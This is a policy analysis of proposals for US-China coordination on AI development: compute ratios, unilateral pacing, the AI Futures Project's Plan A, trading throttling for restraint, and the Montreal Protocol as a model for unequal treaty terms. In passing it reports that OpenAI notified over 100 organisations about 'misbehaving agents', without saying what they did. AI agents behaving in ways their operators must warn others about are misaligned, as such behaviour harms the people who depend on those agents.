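Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) argues for a large American lead on safety grounds. If Chinese labs are level with American ones or close behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models sooner and test them less, and governments will hesitate to regulate. With a comfortable lead, American companies could take more care, and Washington would have more influence over safety in China. Anthropic believes that tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation could "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months. It cites an estimate that stricter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

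In his September essay, Amodei argues that American companies can slow down by no more than their lead, or Chinese projects that haven't slowed will overtake them. He thinks the lead is six to twelve months, but he hopes to gain an extra year or two for safety research before models reach critical levels of capability. That difference helps explain why he wants both tighter export controls, which would lengthen the lead, and coordination with China, which would make the lead less important.

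The coordination has four levels, rising from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express. The speed limit modelled on SALT is the third. Amodei seems confident only about the first. He said in a CBS interview that the two countries could probably sign a bioweapons treaty (Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). By November he was calling a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but he still wanted to coordinate with China while "holding the line on export controls".

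The implied cap would hold both countries to the same rate of progress, although their stocks of chips are unequal and diverging. But a limit on the rate of progress and export controls partly serve the same purpose. On the simple lead-time formula, which ignores copying, an 11:1 advantage in compute is worth about 11 months if effective compute grows thirteenfold a year. If an agreement slowed growth to a doubling each year, a two-year lead would require only a 4:1 advantage. The United States could then meet Anthropic's most ambitious target and still let China go from a ninth of American compute to a quarter. Amodei asks China to accept the limit without offering it those additional chips.

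A very large American lead could also be dangerous. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) argues that Beijing could see such a lead as a sign that its time to act was running out. It cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which warned that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to human-level AI, they might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. Nobody can say how likely that is, but a lead large enough for Washington to feel safe slowing down might also make Beijing feel it had to act.

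### A slowdown the United States could afford alone

Parrack shares Amodei's aim but thinks that the United States has much more room to slow down, because its main advantage is in chips. Pacing might not even add much delay. By October, failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and the company had notified more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents. A pause would also give American labs time to protect their models from theft. Parrack argues that without better security, a rival could wipe out most of the American lead overnight.

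Parrack suggests that the United States could, for example, set its research compute at twice China's and still extend its lead. The next table tests this on the assumptions that research speed rises with the square root of compute, that the United States has 90 units of compute and China 10, that China uses half of its compute for research, and that each country pools its efforts.

| US research compute | US research speed compared with China's | US research speed compared with the first row | Deployment compute, US to China |
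|---|---|---|---|
| 45, half its stock | 3 times | 100% | 9:1 |
| 10, twice China's | 1.4 times | 47% | 16:1 |
| 5, equal to China's | the same | 33% | 17:1 |

If the United States limited itself to twice China's research compute, its research would slow by more than half but still be faster than China's. The United States could adopt this limit without any other country's agreement.

A treaty based on this would cap the ratio of American to Chinese research compute at 2:1 and leave deployment unlimited. China would do better in research than under a cap that preserved the 9:1 ratio, but it would fall further behind in deployment. Each unit of research compute China added would also raise the American limit by two units. Inspection would be the hardest part, because inspectors would have to distinguish research from deployment on chips that can do either.

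ChinaTalk also concludes that the United States could slow down without an agreement. If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese labs would lose about six months of material to learn from, so the gap between the two countries might hardly change. The delay would allow more testing before release, but it wouldn't slow the growth of capabilities inside the companies. Limits on American compute would slow that growth, but the United States would lose part of its lead.

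If these arguments are right, China has less bargaining power than it may think, because the United States can begin slowing down without China's consent. But a unilateral slowdown doesn't reduce the danger from Chinese models, and how long it can last still depends on the US lead over China.

### Letting China approach the frontier

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is the most detailed proposal for a deal. In its version of 2029, the United States is well ahead of China in models and compute, and an unrestrained race would produce superintelligence in 2030. The two governments agree to delay superintelligence until 2040.

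*AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) summarizes the main stages of the scenario. Capabilities rise quickly in the early 2030s. In the mid-2030s, governments pause development when models reach the level of human geniuses, so that researchers can work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Companies then deploy millions of these systems. The necessary verification technology would take one to two years to develop, and the plan assumes a window of about ten years before untrackable compute becomes feasible.

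Plan A would put chips in sites that both governments can audit, but it isn't designed to keep their number low. According to a critique titled *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the plan's privacy rules allow up to 100 billion H100-equivalents worldwide for AI services whose operators may keep records of what users do. That is several thousand times the world's stock at the end of 2025. The rules allow only 100,000 for services that guarantee consumers that nobody keeps their data.

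According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the plan would prohibit intelligence explosions driven by automated research and require total research transparency. Most progress would come from additional chips, while regulators held back improvements in algorithms. Regulators would use the published research to identify which improvements to hold back.

Plan A therefore implies the same capability cap and speed limit for the United States and China, with no fixed ratio for chips. The table shows how this would divide the burdens and benefits between them.

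| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Gives up | Secret methods and, in time, much of its lead in models | Secret methods, some control over sensitive research, and new advanced open models |
| Keeps or gains | Its larger stock of chips and a view into Chinese data centres | Access to American methods, time to catch up, and a view into American data centres |

Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* describes a proposal to put Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, so that each country could destroy the other's compute if the agreement failed. The scenario calls this "mutually assured compute destruction", after the nuclear doctrine.

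A contributor to the scenario prefers a variant called Plan A\*, according to a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement. It would let algorithms improve but severely restrict the supply of chips, which the contributor thinks could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Plan A\* is harder to negotiate because the two governments would have to decide who gets the few chips that factories still produce. Plan A can leave the ratio of chips open because it lets both countries' stocks grow.

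### Trading restrictions for restraint

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) assume that China won't sign an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. Their subtitle, *Trade Throttling for Pacing*, suggests that the United States would refrain from holding Chinese AI back if China agreed to slow down as well. The most obvious way to throttle Chinese AI would be to cut off China's supply of chips and the machines for making them.

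Goldstein and Salib's premise rules out a permanent 9:1 ratio or a percentage cut with no end date. The remaining options are an equal ceiling or a ratio that narrows on a schedule until the two sides are equal. They thus offer China better terms than Amodei does, but a worse alternative if it refuses.

A simple example shows what the threat of throttling can achieve. Suppose AI is worth 100 a year to the two countries together. In an open race, China expects to win 25 and subtracts 10 for the dangers of racing, so it will accept any deal worth more than 15. The United States expects to win 75 but fears the dangers more and subtracts 50, so it will accept any deal worth more than 25. Now suppose throttling would reduce China's winnings in a race to 10 and raise those of the United States to 90.

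| | Smallest share China would accept | Largest share the US would grant China |
|---|---|---|
| Without throttling | 15 | 75 |
| If throttling follows a refusal | 0 | 60 |

The threat of throttling moves the range of possible deals 15 points in America's favour, but the range stays 60 points wide, which is the sum of the harms that the two governments expect from a race. Throttling would help most if China resists because it expects to catch up. If China refuses on principle to take less than half, the threat narrows the range for China's share from 50–75 to 50–60, because the United States then has less reason to be generous.

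Greater fear of AI in Beijing would widen the range, but there is little sign of it. Chan (2026) explains in *China is scared of AI* that Chinese companies and policymakers think runaway self-improvement is still a long way off, partly because a shortage of chips slows their progress. They worry more about social instability and political control, though cyberattacks have begun to receive attention. Export controls add to the chip shortage, so they may weaken one of the best reasons China could have for wanting a slowdown.

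The threat of new restrictions also works only if there is something left to restrict. The United States already blocks most sales of advanced chips and has just tightened the rules on remote access. Anthropic's paper identifies remaining gaps, such as in controls on older chipmaking machines and their maintenance. The United States may now have more leverage from offering to lift restrictions than from threatening to add them. But China would have to believe that the restrictions would end if it signed, and Amodei's plan would keep them in place whatever China did. Past offers have also had limited appeal. Beijing held back when Washington approved sales of H200 chips this year.

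### Terms that please one capital and repel the other

Friedman's main objection to Plan A is that facing a shared danger doesn't settle how two rivals should divide power. Access to algorithms, time to catch up and a place near the frontier would attract Beijing, but these are the concessions Washington is least likely to make. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment. Better inspections can't solve this, because they only show whether each side is keeping to terms it has already accepted.

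In the last example, the two governments cared only about their own payoffs, so they had 60 points to bargain over. If the United States insisted on keeping 80 of the 100 points for strategic reasons and China insisted on at least 30, no division would satisfy both. Fear of a catastrophe could reduce both demands, and the AI Futures Project expects this to happen as AI grows more powerful. Friedman doubts it, arguing that Chinese leaders might understand the risks perfectly well and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to stronger AI under an international consortium.

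He also thinks Plan A would require each country to do what the other's institutions are better suited to. An American president would have to direct private companies and data centres despite Congress and the courts, and the Communist Party would have to allow open research and independent audits.

Friedman reports that the scenario gives Plan A a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening, and about a 48 per cent chance of collapse or serious damage within ten years if it does. Together, these estimates imply a chance of about 2 to 8 per cent that Plan A happens and avoids both outcomes for a decade. It may still be worth pursuing, since the alternatives may be worse, but governments should prefer a version that leaves them better off even if it fails halfway.

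*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes between the two governments. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after deployment, which alarms American regulators but not Chinese ones. The US president calls Xi, the two bargain and threaten, and Xi finally agrees to a ban that covers both countries. The critique asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". Governments would be reluctant to make their data centres vulnerable to a rival without knowing what steps come between a complaint and an attack.

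A scenario co-author replied that even this loose arrangement improves on the present, and invited better ideas. Two-party treaties often work without a tie-breaking vote. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a Standing Consultative Commission in 1972 to discuss complaints about SALT, and it could decide nothing unless both agreed. But a treaty needs a default rule for disputed methods. If a disputed method stays legal until both governments ban it, the rule favours whoever invented it. If it stays banned until both allow it, either government can block the other's breakthroughs, and the one whose rival innovates faster will use that power more.

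Amodei's wish to keep the lead "as large as possible" fits Qian's suspicion that no lead would satisfy Washington. Qian examines six popular reasons for thinking that China is catching up, and finds them irrelevant to the frontier or poorly informed. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but this can't make up for its lack of chips. Fears of a brain drain are also exaggerated, since 87 of 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025.

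This matters for a ratio cap because Washington may judge the ratio by things it doesn't cover. A US negotiator who has secured 5:1 in compute can still point to Chinese factories, robots or power plants and ask for 9:1. The same strengths may make Beijing less interested in a deal. The critique of Plan A lists batteries, industrial robots, machine tools and many other products in which China leads, and expresses doubt that such a confident country would accept very intrusive inspections to avoid falling behind in one technology. The scenario's author replied that the side falling behind usually has more reason to want a deal, so if China caught up, the United States would become the more eager side. That suggests the better time to negotiate equal terms is when neither government is sure which of them will be ahead.

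Some critics would avoid the question of shares for now. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) argues against any package deal and for keeping safety talks separate from the economic contest, since Chinese state media already warn that such talks could become a tool of containment. It would settle for each side learning what the other fears and how the other is responding. Friedman would begin with mutual notifications, common tests for a few catastrophic capabilities, limited access to civilian data centres and conditional relief from export controls. This conditional relief is a smaller version of the trade that Goldstein and Salib propose. If Washington released a limited number of chips for each step China took, either side could stop after a disappointing round without losing much.

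### A treaty that gave the weaker side more

None of the naval and nuclear treaties is a good example of compensating a party for a lower limit. The best precedent for unequal terms that favour weaker parties is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. These were mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. Rich countries used most CFCs, while China and India were just beginning to build refrigerators in large numbers.

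The protocol let developing countries delay their cuts by ten years if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled substances per person a year. During the delay they could increase their use up to that level, which was far above what China or India then consumed. Rich countries later brought their own deadlines forward, so the gap between the two groups' final deadlines for phasing out CFCs grew to 14 years.

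| Step for CFCs | Rich countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 1989 | 1999 |
| Large cut | 75% by 1994 | 85% by 2007 |
| Phase-out | 1996 | 2010 |

The delay wasn't enough for China and India, which stayed out at first and asked for help with the cost of substitutes. In London in 1990, the parties agreed to create a Multilateral Fund. It would start with $160 million for three years and receive another $80 million if the two countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Rich and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the fund, and a vote passes only with a majority of each group. China became the fund's largest recipient.

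The treaty also pressured countries to join by banning trade in the controlled substances with those that stayed outside. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. The parties have phased out about 99 per cent of the substances covered, and a 2022 UN scientific assessment projected that the ozone layer over most of the world would recover to its 1980 level by around 2040.

Compliance was good but imperfect. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. A year later Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace a large part of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again.

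### What would carry over to AI

The ozone treaty set an absolute ceiling that limited growth during the delay before cuts began, then required percentage cuts. The same design could work for compute. Suppose the United States froze its stock at 90 units while China grew from 10 to 30, and then both cut by half, to 45 and 15. China would accept a lower limit than the United States, but the US advantage would have shrunk from 9:1 to 3:1.

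The delay would have to be much shorter than ten years. If China doubled its chips every year while the American stock stayed fixed, it would catch up in a little over three years. A ten-year delay would therefore allow China to overtake the United States, unless a ceiling stopped it first.

A delay might also offend Chinese pride less than a ratio would, because it gives the lower-ranked state a privilege. But although China was content to be classed as a developing country in 1987, a government that now describes itself as a leading AI power might be less comfortable with that label, and American negotiators would certainly question it.

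Money would achieve less for compute than it did for refrigerators. The Multilateral Fund paid the extra cost of switching to substitutes, which engineers could estimate, and collected more than $4 billion in its first three decades. At late-2025 stock levels, raising China from a ninth of American compute to three-fifths would take about eight million more H100s. These would cost more than $300 billion at $40,000 each, although newer chips could do the same work for less.

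The United States would give up less if it compensated China with access to AI. It could guarantee Chinese companies a fixed amount of compute or the use of its best models. In the example from the section on cheating, a 9:1 cap is worth 90 to the stronger state and 10 to the weaker. The stronger state could hand over benefits worth 20 and still have 70, compared with 40 in a race. But the guarantee would be worth little if the United States could withdraw it in a crisis. Putting the data centres in a neutral country might help, and so might a rule that releases China from its limit as soon as the supply stops. Neither would satisfy Chinese leaders who want their own chips for military reasons.

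The largest difference is that using CFCs gave no country power over another. A Chinese factory that kept using them for ten more years did the United States little harm, whereas ten more years of growth in Chinese compute could change the military balance. The American case for the ozone treaty was also unusually strong. Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), cites official estimates that the United States would gain more than a trillion dollars from cutting its own CFCs even if no other country did. Parrack and ChinaTalk similarly claim that the United States could safely begin pacing alone. If the US government believed them, it might be more willing to grant China a delay.

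Verification would also be harder. Montzka and Rigby could detect cheating from outside China because CFC-11 drifts across borders, but a hidden data centre leaves no such trace in the air.

### Where third countries would stand

A cap on only two countries would push growth elsewhere. Suppose the United States and China accept limits of 50 and 30 units of compute, and the rest of the world starts with 10 and doubles its stock each year. After three years the rest of the world would have 80 units, as much as the two countries combined. Some of that compute would belong to American and Chinese companies building abroad. The two governments would need other countries to join, suppliers to refuse to sell to those that didn't, or an escalator clause like the one Britain obtained in 1930.

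The United States and China couldn't simply impose these terms. Friedman points out that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands control essential parts of the chip supply and would bargain for exemptions, security guarantees and a share of the profits. Taiwan would have particular reason to worry about an agreement that made its factories less important. Canada and Mongolia might also object to hosting data centres that a foreign power had the right to destroy.

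Sinha, who ranks India third in AI, notes in The New Indian Express that every measure for slowing China also slows anyone else behind the leaders. A permanent ceiling based on current compute holdings would hurt India more than China because India has less compute. Plan A would ban practices that most nations consider unsafe, with votes "weighted by bargaining clout", which would give India limited influence. According to The Korea Times, China is courting countries in India's position through its proposed World AI Cooperation Organization and two United Nations initiatives.

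The ozone treaty persuaded developing countries such as India to join by letting them increase their use of CFCs, funding their switch to alternatives, and banning trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty. The Scher draft includes a measure similar to the trade ban, a presumption against selling chips to countries outside the agreement. A growth allowance would be harder to copy, because if negotiators set it per person, as they did for CFCs, India could claim as much compute as China and more than the United States.
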